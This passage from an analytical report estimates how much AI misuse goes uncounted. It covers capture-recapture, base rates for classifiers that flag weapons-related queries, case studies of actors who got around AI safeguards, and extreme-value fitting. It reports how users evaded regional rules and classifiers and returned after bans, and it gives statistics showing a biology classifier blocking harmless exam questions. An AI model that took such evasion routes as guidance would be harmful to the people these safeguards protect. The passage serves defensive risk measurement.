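Researchers can also divide the events into severity bands and run capture-recapture in each, so that small and large events get different corrections. A similar problem arises in counting migrant deaths in the Mediterranean, where some boats sink without any report. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines data from several reporting systems with the death toll of each known incident to estimate the total number of incidents and deaths.

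### Evidence from road injuries

Road safety researchers have compared police records with hospital records and injury registries for decades. Rafe and Das (2026) review the results in *Counting the Uncounted*. A French study of 59,714 casualties found that police had recorded 37.7% of them, and a later correction using registry data raised the national police count 3.4-fold. In Scotland, police had no record of 45% of road casualties admitted to hospital. In Hyderabad, India, only 2.3% of non-fatal injuries treated in outpatient clinics were reported to the police. A multiplier taken from one country would therefore be unreliable in another.

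The main objections to capture-recapture are familiar from AI. The epidemiologists Hook and Regal reviewed the method in 1995 and found that the assumptions that fail most often are that sources detect cases independently and that every case is equally likely to be detected. A bad crash brings both the police and an ambulance, so their records overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. In Hong Kong, police recorded nearly 60% of casualties who needed hospital care but only about a third of the children and cyclists among them. An analysis of 54 studies that linked crash and hospital records found that match rates varied widely, and warned that a high match rate doesn't prove the linkage is good.

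Rafe and Das studied five million Texas police reports and found that officers recorded at most about 3% of the pregnant drivers that birth statistics would predict. Officers were far more likely to record a pregnancy if the driver was hurt, with an odds ratio of 21.7.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI misuse. Theodoro knows of no earlier attempt to count the actions missing from AI agents' logs, but lists a few related uses of the method, such as estimating how many flaws a security audit by language models has missed. In another, researchers used several AI models to estimate the number of labelling errors and got intervals so wide that a raw count was just as useful.

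AI companies could try capture-recapture with their lists of banned accounts, by comparing payment details or other identifiers in encrypted form. This method estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. The estimate would probably be too high, because someone who misuses only one company's model cannot appear on the other's list. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 malicious users, 200 of whom use both, and each company independently bans 30% of its own. The lists would have 300 names each and share 18, which gives an estimate of 5,000 (300 × 300 / 18) when the real number is 1,800.

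## Interpreting refused and flagged weapons-related queries

AI companies' logs of flagged queries include some misuse that never reaches a public database, and companies see these queries before anyone gets hurt. They are imperfect precursors, however, because most people who send them mean no harm, and a company can change the number of flags by adjusting its own software.

### How a query comes to be flagged

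OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to scan what ChatGPT users write. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and dismiss them, ban the user or pass the case on for a longer investigation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that banned users can appeal, and that the company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, filters also block any biology answer that looks unsafe, with human review only when needed.

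A flagged query isn't always refused. When a classifier flags a biology request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

The pseudonymous tester seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 also refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the evaluation company Vals AI. Neither result gives the false-positive rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose the questions. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* gives Anthropic's early figure for flagged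 requests as under 5% across all sessions.

Company policy also affects the number of refused and flagged queries. According to its safety document *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI turned on biological and chemical safeguards for that model without definitive evidence that it could give meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons. A precaution like this can produce many new flags even if the number of attackers hasn't grown.

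### Queries, accounts, people and efforts

The same activity gives very different totals depending on the unit. The figures in this table are invented.

| Who sent the queries | Flagged queries | Accounts | People | Efforts of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student revising for a toxicology exam | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One person who opens new accounts after each ban | 300 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Customers of a reseller | 900 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
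| A weapons team | 2,000 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 3,212 | 15 | 22 | 4 |

A company could truthfully report any of the four totals. The number of efforts is closest to what a risk estimate needs, because a group planning one attack is one potential precursor no matter how many messages it sends.

In real cases, the number of accounts can differ widely from the number of users behind them. Anthropic found one account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team that was building a drone swarm, though the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Counts of child-safety reports have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for January to June 2026, but OpenAI has noted that several reports can concern the same user or item.

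Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 but doesn't break them down by type of misuse. The total can include people who broke no safety rule but used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or 11%. That isn't the error rate for all bans, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and a scammer may open another account instead.

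### The base-rate calculation

Suppose 100 million people use a model in a year, and 10 of them really intend to build a weapon. The classifier flags 90% of the people who mean harm (its sensitivity) and 0.01% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). It therefore catches 9 of the 10, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

P(real | flagged) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

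Here s is the sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate, and b is the share of users with real intent, which in this case is 1 in 10 million. The result is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100.

| Scenario | Real people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Looser classifier, false-positive rate of 0.02% | 9 | 20,000 | 20,009 |
| Ten times as many people with real intent | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |

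Loosening the classifier doubles the count even though the threat is the same, while a tenfold rise in the threat adds less than 1%. Chance alone typically moves a count of 10,000 by about 100 in either direction, so an analyst watching the total would probably miss the rise.

Epidemiologists correct for false positives by subtracting the expected number and dividing the remainder by the sensitivity. Here that gives (10,009 − 10,000) / 0.9, or 10 people, which is correct. But if the company thought its false-positive rate was 0.0099% instead of 0.01%, an error of 1%, it would subtract only 9,900 and estimate 121 people, about twelve times the true number.

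The false-positive rate also has to match the unit being counted, whether messages or users. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of messages, and each user sent 1,000 messages a year, independent errors would affect 9.5% of users at least once, or 9.5 million out of 100 million. The real number would probably be lower, because the classifier would repeatedly flag the same users, such as biology students and thriller writers.

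Human review makes a count more informative. If reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the dangerous ones, about 100 innocent people and 8 dangerous ones would remain. Each remaining case would have a 7.5% chance of involving a dangerous person. This assumes that reviewers can recognise intent from a conversation, but a good cover story could fool both them and the classifier.

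### Anthropic's biological misuse cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives a rare count of distinct research efforts. The company found roughly 35 in 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could serve either medicine or weapons.

Most of the 35 efforts were ordinary science, but McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, left this out and described them as potentially concerning. Multiplying by 12 to get 420 efforts a year would also be wrong, because it would count a year-long project 12 times. Anthropic's search started from state institutions, so it can't show how many lone individuals ask about weapons.

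The report also contains five hand-picked case studies, three on viruses and two on venoms and toxins. The users got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude, and some disguised their work. They are working scientists, and Anthropic writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm" and doesn't take the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

The uplift varied between cases. In one, Anthropic judged that its weakest models had given limited, mostly clerical help over several weeks. In another, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. This saved time, but the model did none of the laboratory work.

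A count of blocked requests would have missed much of this activity. In three of the five cases, the biological classifier let most or all of the work through because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. A breakdown of bans by reason could also have missed the two toxin cases, since Anthropic banned those accounts for breaking its regional rules.

Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Skilled actors know that AI companies are watching, so they present their work as legitimate research. Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

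If this is right, a classifier's average sensitivity is misleading, and flag counts would be least reliable for the most severe risks. Suppose nine of the ten dangerous people in the earlier example are careless novices, each with a 95% chance of being flagged, and the tenth is a trained virologist with a 45% chance. The average is still 90%, but the person most capable of causing a catastrophe would probably not be flagged.

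Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgments because the company withholds the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. Another company might draw the line between ordinary and suspicious research differently. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who thinks companies are in an uncomfortable position when they make such value judgments without democratic oversight.

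### From a flagged query to an attack

A flagged query leads to an attack only if the person who sent it means harm, persists after a refusal, has enough skill, obtains the materials and carries out the plan. AI companies can see the early stages of this process much better than the later ones.

| Link | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Intent | Reviewers' judgments, mostly unpublished |
| Persistence | Repeat requests and new accounts, when the company can link them to the same person |
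| Capability | Tests of what models can do, and signs of skill in conversations |
| Materials | Occasional mentions in conversations, and the records of suppliers and governments |
| Execution | Past attacks without AI, and very few cases with it |

Conversations sometimes contain evidence of what users have access to or have done, as well as what they intend. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report discussed data with labels suggesting that the research group had physical access to the virus. In a case involving conventional weapons, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. Within hours, the group asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. But a few such cases are not enough to estimate the probability of any link in the chain.

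The links also depend on one another, which affects any attempt to multiply them as in the water utility example. Suppose that 0.1% of flagged users mean harm and 10% have access to a laboratory. The share with both would be 0.01% only if the two were independent. It could be far lower if nearly everyone with laboratory access is a legitimate scientist, or higher if people who mean harm seek out laboratory jobs. The analyst needs to know what share of those who mean harm have access, and no company has published that.

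### What a block shows

A blocked user may give up, wait and try again, or switch to another tool or method, a form of displacement. Anthropic's cases include several people who carried on. In May 2026 it banned the accounts behind a platform that served virologists, but the operator was back within days and later sent sensitive prompts to more permissive models. The Yemeni group had already built simulation software that didn't need Claude. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests, but the hacker still used it to build spyware.

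These cases can't show how often blocks work, because people who give up after being blocked don't become case studies. A banned user's disappearance is also hard to interpret, since OpenAI has found that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Suppose a company bans 100 people who mean harm, and 40 come back but the other 60 don't. The company can't tell from its logs how many of those 60 gave up and how many switched to another company's model.

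Analysts don't know what a blocked user would have done without the block. Because most blocked users were harmless, counting every block as a prevented attack would overstate both the threat and the number of attacks the safeguards stopped. Counting every block as harmless would leave out the few serious attempts.

### Flagged accounts and later violence

At least one person whose account OpenAI had flagged and banned later committed a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and died by suicide. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

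O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's earlier decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and staff reviewed and banned it in June 2025. They didn't tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the original account.

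Other organisations also had warning signs. The games platform Roblox had banned an account linked to the attacker, and the authorities had dealt with the attacker before, according to RED FM's *OpenAI banned Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's account prior to attack* (2026). An analyst therefore can't assume that the ChatGPT flag was the only chance to intervene, or that a referral would have prevented the attack.

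The strength of the signal is disputed. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued (*OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, Tech Times UK, 2026). The magazine *Mother Jones* has published what it says are the attacker's chats, but it did not disclose its sources (*'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

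The case is useful for risk estimation because it shows that a flagged user can return after a ban, that violence can follow eight months later, and that reviewers can judge a dangerous person to be below the threshold for referral even after a system has detected them. It provides little evidence about the tail, since the 33 casualties would fall short of the SB 53 threshold of more than 50 even if all the injuries were serious.

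We can't calculate a rate from this case because OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts it banned for similar reasons. One attacker among 10,000 such accounts would be a rate 100 times higher than one among a million. The number of attackers is also uncertain, because people noticed this account when its owner became notorious, and nobody has published a systematic check of other attackers' accounts. Even if a complete search had found only this one, the 95% interval for the expected number would run from 0.03 to 5.6.

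A better study would choose a group of flagged accounts before anyone knew the outcomes, then count how many of their owners committed violence. But the company would ban some users and report others to the police, which would change the results. In a recent Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his side of the conversation. If no attack follows, we won't know whether the referral prevented one.

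### What developers would need to publish

To calculate a rate, an analyst first needs the number of users and queries that the classifier scanned, broken down by model and product. A company's total user count is too broad a denominator if the classifier runs only on its strongest models. The report also has to state whether it counts queries, accounts, people or efforts, and how staff linked accounts belonging to the same person.

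Developers would also need to say which version of the classifier produced each count and when its threshold changed. They could make the old and new counts comparable by running both versions on the same month of traffic. If the old version flagged 10,000 people and the new one flagged 20,000, the analyst could halve the new version's counts before looking for a trend. Developers would need to repeat the comparison as people's use of the model changed.

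Staff can estimate how many flags are false by reviewing a random sample, but finding the dangerous people whom the classifier missed is much harder. If it missed one person among 100 million, a review of a million randomly chosen unflagged users would find nobody 99% of the time. By the rule of three, developers could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the classifier had missed no more than about 300 people. They would have to estimate sensitivity from staged attempts instead, and the testers they hire may not behave like real attackers.

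Publishing detailed error rates could help attackers find gaps in the safeguards. Developers could reduce that risk by publishing rates only for broad categories, after a delay, and giving the details to an auditor.

Finally, analysts need to know how many cases reviewers dismissed, investigated further or referred to the police, and how many led to bans. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. Since OpenAI had already loosened its criteria, a rise in referrals wouldn't necessarily mean a rise in threats.

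OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing any of these figures. It may not have some of them, because only the police can say whether a person they investigated had a weapon or a workable plan.

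## Testing whether everyday misuse and mass-casualty attempts come from the same actors

Extrapolating from small events to large ones assumes that one process produces both. For AI misuse, this means that the scams and data thefts in the records lie on the same frequency-severity curve as the catastrophes an analyst wants to predict. If different people commit them for different reasons, the events form a mixture, a set produced by two or more processes or groups of actors. The total curve is then the sum of one curve per group:

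F(x) = λ₁ × P₁(X ≥ x) + λ₂ × P₂(X ≥ x) + …

Each term is the formula for a single frequency-severity curve, where λ₁ is the number of attempts the first group makes per year, λ₂ is the number the second group makes, and so on.

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose everyday misuse causes 1,000 events a year of at least 1 unit of harm, with a tail index of 2, so that each tenfold rise in severity cuts the frequency a hundredfold. A second group makes one attempt a decade, which has a 10% chance of exceeding 10,000 units and otherwise does no harm.

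| Severity of at least | Everyday misuse, per year | Second group, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01001 |

An analyst who extends the everyday curve to 10,000 units predicts one event of that size every 100,000 years. The true rate is about one per century, so the prediction is 1,000 times too low.

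An analyst would probably not notice the mistake from five years of data. There is a 61% chance that the second group makes no attempt in that time, and a 95% chance that it has no success. The analyst would also have about 5,000 everyday events, enough to estimate the tail index to within about 0.06. The 95% interval for the frequency at 10,000 units would then run from 0.000006 to 0.000017 a year, but the true figure is about 600 times its upper bound. Collecting more everyday events would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

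A mixture of actors can also make the extrapolation too high. Fraudsters cannot steal more than their victims own, and a gang may avoid attacks that would bring in the army. If everyday misuse has limits like these, its frequency drops off before severity reaches catastrophic levels.

### Heinrich's triangle

Workplace safety researchers have argued for decades about the same assumption, that minor and severe incidents have similar causes. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many managers and regulators inferred that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents, which follows only if the assumption is true. Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original data are no longer available.

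Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, distinguishes whether the triangle describes accident counts from whether a fall in minor injuries predicts a fall in serious ones. The triangle usually does describe the counts, and European Union statistics roughly fit it, according to *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015). But the shape is not evidence of a common cause, because the invented table above has it too, even though its small and large events are unrelated.

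The prediction has a weaker record. Over about a decade, rates of serious injury and death fell much more slowly than rates of minor injury, according to *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals. If the ratio of serious to minor injuries were fixed, both rates would have fallen by the same proportion. A former global safety director of General Motors, interviewed for Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers were unrelated to those causing sprains and strains.

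In one of the largest tests, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death.

| Incident in the previous year | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
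|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent effect came from size. A mine where people work more hours has more sprains and more deaths, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. After adjusting for size, ordinary injuries barely predicted deaths, while events that hurt nobody still had a small effect. About three-quarters of those events were falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore speculate that these events share causes with deaths, while ordinary injuries don't. They found no fixed ratio between lesser incidents and deaths, but they expect a mine that reduces its lesser incidents to have fewer deaths, by an unknown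 proportion.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, injured 180 others and cost more than $1.5 billion. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire.

The refinery had a very low injury rate. Its managers had reported a "best ever" rate to a senior BP executive eight months earlier, and company leaders who considered stepping in decided against it because injuries had fallen. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) concluded that the rate was a "misleading indicator" of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reports that an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker also found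 that BP had misread its improving injury rates.

Injury rates mostly reflect simple accidents such as falls. The official rate didn't include deaths, so the three deaths at the site in 2004 had no effect on it.

Other small events at the refinery did point to the danger. Leaks from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same vent stack had released flammable material eight times before, and staff had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. These leaks came from the same process that caused the explosion, but BP mistakenly relied on the small events that were easiest to count.

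Plentiful data on AI misuse may not be relevant to catastrophic risk. There are many phishing complaints, for example, but a fall in phishing would be poor evidence that a water utility is safe. Attempts to break into utilities' control systems would be much more relevant, even if there were only a dozen.

### Motives and the historical record

Most criminals in AI misuse records want money, so they have little financial reason to attempt mass killing. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, a Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of stolen data. Extortionists need victims who can pay, and an attack that killed hundreds of people would prompt a far larger manhunt than a data theft.

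The people who have tried to use chemical or biological weapons look different. The *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, contains chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, failed attempts and plots with an ideological motive. *Pick Your POICN*, the paper that introduced it, covers 517 events from 1990 to 2017.

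*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a successor dataset with 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, including 28 that involved a biological agent or toxin. The weapons are known to have killed people in only 65 of the 284 cases, with 546 deaths in total.

A few organisations account for the worst periods. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo caused a surge of attacks in the early 1990s, as did al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. At least 43% of all the attacks took place amid an insurgency. Because the attacks cluster in these surges, few years are close to the average of about eight attacks. Fraud complaints arrive steadily, whereas λ₂ can jump when one organisation decides to pursue these weapons.

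Aum's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The cult had already used nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, so an analyst might have found a useful warning in its past attacks, though not in Japan's ordinary crime figures. Would-be attackers also move between weapons. Of 32 abandoned plots in Binder's data, at least 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. Bomb plots may therefore be better evidence about would-be mass-casualty attackers than AI-assisted scams are.

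POICN is problematic evidence that the groups are separate because its compilers selected events for their ideological motive, which excluded most ordinary criminals. When Binder and colleagues began collecting purely criminal cases, they found 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries. In a separate database of individual attackers, all 12 people whose plots each killed five or more had criminal motives.

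An attacker doesn't need an ideology to hurt many people. Some criminals in these data caused mass casualties through ignorance or indifference, and a gang that attacks a hospital's computers could do the same. But "criminal" here covers anyone without an ideological cause, including people who poisoned the public to punish an employer or a business rival. About three-quarters of the criminals in the database of individuals acted alone, while about three-quarters of the ideological attackers belonged to formal groups. The cases weaken the idea that only terrorists attempt mass harm, but they don't show that fraud gangs attempt it.

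### What AI has made more alike

Investigators used to treat skill as a clue to an attacker's identity, taking a long campaign against many well-defended targets as a sign of a government and clumsy malware as a sign of an amateur. Anthropic now finds that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. A state espionage operator, several profit-seeking criminals and a lone hacktivist all sustained campaigns against multiple victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

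One group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies on several continents, and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. At least two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen AI access keys and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

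Different classes of hacker have also converged on similar methods. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI agents carried out most stages of an intrusion while humans chose the targets. Less than a year later, it had found the same method in every class of hacker it investigated. Anyone can download software that reproduces much of the setup.

In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that an account holder's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the account's risk score, and the number of attack techniques the account used correlated at 0.27 with the score. Each explains less than a tenth of the variation. The November 2025 campaign got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because its operators had built a system in which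 the AI chained the techniques together and chose many of the next steps itself.

These findings are about methods, but an extrapolation also depends on what people want to do with those methods. Guru and colleagues published no breakdown by motive, so their study can't show whether spies, thieves and hacktivists have different severity curves. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) write in *The PPOu Framework* that the likelihood of misuse depends on actors' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. AI can supply skill and labour to almost anyone, but it probably won't change a thief's intention to steal.

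The spread of skills may matter most among people who already want to cause mass casualties. Binder finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, which has probably prevented some deaths. In the invented example, doubling the second group's chance of success from 10% to 20% doubles the frequency of catastrophes, while a tenfold rise in everyday misuse increases it by less than 1%. An analyst who tracked only the total number of incidents would be alarmed by the rise in everyday misuse but miss the change in the second group's chance of success.

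### Cyber and biological catastrophes

A billion-dollar cyberattack is much closer to everyday misuse than a biological attack is. The gangs behind everyday misuse could cause one with the same methods and for the same reason. Anthropic reports that, in one break-in, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took data from thousands of a software supplier's customers. If 3,000 customers each lost $350,000, an invented figure, the total would pass $1 billion. To cause losses that large, an attacker with the same motive would need to find a bigger or more careless supplier.

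Criminals also change targets quickly. The Russian speaker who had stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology companies later used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. This supports treating profit-driven intrusions in different industries as one process.

Even so, the attacks at the far end of the cyber curve probably come from a mixture of actors. NotPetya, the 2017 malware that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, looked like ransomware, but the US government blamed the Russian military. Its creators had made the damage practically impossible to reverse, which makes no sense for an extortionist. A curve fitted to ransomware payments would not have accounted for the motive behind one of the costliest cyberattacks on record. Cyberattacks that kill people are even less like ordinary crime, unless the attackers don't care about the consequences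 or don't understand what they have broken into.

The case for extrapolating from everyday misuse to biological catastrophes is very weak. A scammer has neither the laboratory nor the motive to build a biological weapon. There is also no series of small AI-assisted biological attacks from which to fit a slope, and flagged queries are a poor substitute for data on attacks.

Past attempts are a better starting point, though they don't give a precise answer. Binder's 28 biological attacks and attempts over 35 years average 0.8 a year. None appears to have crossed SB 53's casualty threshold. If none did, the upper bound on the chance that an attempt crosses it is about 10%, so the upper bound on the rate is about 0.08 a year, or one in 12 years. That bound is based on a period when attackers had little or no help from AI, and it excludes state weapons programmes, which need a separate term.

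The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases don't fit neatly into either group, and the company doesn't accuse them of intending harm. If research like theirs led to a catastrophe, the cause could be a laboratory accident or a government's later decision, and neither has much to do with how often criminals misuse chatbots.

### Checks to run before extrapolating

The analyst should first split the records by motive and target, then fit a curve to each group. Attackers' skill is no longer a reliable way to sort the records, but what attackers do once they get in is still informative. They may demand a ransom, sell the data, quietly copy files for months or destroy equipment.

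Even a handful of unusual events can change the answer. Suppose a year's records contain 990 thefts with a tail index of 2 and 10 acts of sabotage with an index of 0.7, all of at least 1 unit. Fitted together, they give an index of about 1.96 and a forecast of 0.000014 events a year above 10,000 units. Fitted separately, they give 0.016, more than 1,000 times as many. With only ten acts of sabotage, the separate estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.0003 to 0.9. But even the bottom of that interval is about 20 times the combined forecast. (Partial pooling, which lets the groups inform each other, can reduce the uncertainty.)

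Some motives will be unknown. Binder's data give no ideology for 45 of the 284 attacks (16%), although investigators usually study such attacks closely. AI misuse records will omit the motive more often, so the analyst should repeat the estimate, assigning the unknown cases to each group in turn.

The next check is for a bend in the combined curve. An upward bend at high severities suggests a second group, unless it comes from the value assigned to a death or from better detection of large events. A straight line is much less informative. In the first invented example, the second group overtakes everyday misuse at about 316 units, a level that events of either kind reach only once in 50 years. The largest everyday event in five years would typically be about 85 units, so the data would usually end well below the bend. If one enormous event did appear, an analyst might discard it as an outlier,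 even though it could be the only sign of the second group.

Analysts can also test whether small-event rates predict large ones across places or periods, as Yorio and Moore did with mines. For example, they could check whether industries with many small AI-assisted intrusions in one year have more losses above $10 million in the next. The comparison has to adjust for exposure, such as the number of firms in each industry. Suppose one industry has 10,000 firms, 500 small intrusions and 10 large ones, and another has 1,000 firms, 50 small intrusions and 1 large one. The first industry has more of both only because it has more firms. The rates per firm are the same in both industries, so these figures provide no evidence that small intrusions predict large ones.

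A rough comparison over time is evidence against a single process producing both fraud and mass-casualty terrorism. Complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from about 300,000 in 2017 to more than a million in 2025. In Binder's data, which run to mid-2024, 2017 was the last year with more than ten chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear events of any kind. Late reports may add some recent plots to Binder's data, but the two series have clearly not risen together.

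Tests like these need many large events. The mining study included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year, whereas AI misuse has caused no catastrophes. An analyst can test whether $10,000 losses predict $10 million ones, but a positive result would support extrapolating only up to about $10 million.

If the checks are inconclusive, adding a second group to the formula, weighted by the probability that it exists, is safer than leaving it out. In the first example, an analyst who thought there was a 1% chance of such a group would estimate 0.00011 catastrophes a year, 11 times the extrapolated figure. At 50%, the estimate would be about 500 times that figure. The evidence that would settle whether the group exists is mostly in terrorism databases and police and intelligence files, and another 5,000 fraud reports would barely change the probability.

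## Fitting extreme value distributions and how far they extrapolate

After sorting the records by motive and target, an analyst has groups of losses that might each come from one process. The analyst can then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations, to fit a curve to the largest losses in a group and extend the curve to losses larger than any in the group. Hydrologists use the theory for floods, and insurers for natural disasters.

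### Peaks over a threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method ignores every loss below a chosen threshold, u. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a loss exceeds u follows roughly the same formula once u is high enough, whatever the smaller losses look like. That formula is the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the severity of an event, y is the excess over the threshold u, σ is a scale in dollars, and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the far tail falls like a Pareto tail with index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

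The probability of very large losses depends heavily on the shape ξ. Suppose the threshold u and the scale σ are both $10 million. A loss above the threshold then has a 1% chance of exceeding $1 billion when ξ is 1, a 0.04% chance when ξ is 0.5, and practically no chance when ξ is zero.

Analysts check the fit by plotting the average excess over a threshold, and the estimate of ξ, against the threshold. If the losses follow the formula, the average excess forms a straight line and the estimate of ξ stays level. The average-excess plot fails when α is 1 or less, because the average excess is then infinite. Analysts also use a quantile plot, which compares the observed losses with those the fitted curve predicts.

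### The Hill estimator and the choice of threshold

For a pure Pareto tail, the Hill estimator gives the index directly:

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u)]

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k losses above u. The formula works because ln(x/u) averages 1/α in a Pareto tail. The standard error of α̂ is about α̂/√k. For losses of $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $150 million and a threshold of $10 million, the logarithms add up to 5.38, so the estimate is 5/5.38, or 0.93, with a standard error of 0.42.

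The estimate depends on the threshold. In another invented example, 1,000 losses occur each year, and each has a 1/(1 + x) chance of exceeding x million dollars. The true tail index is 1, and an average of about one loss a year exceeds $1 billion.

| Threshold | Losses above it | Typical estimate of α | Reported standard error | Forecast above $1 billion, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 909 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 28 |
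| $1 million | 500 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 3.4 |
| $10 million | 91 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| $100 million | 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.0 |

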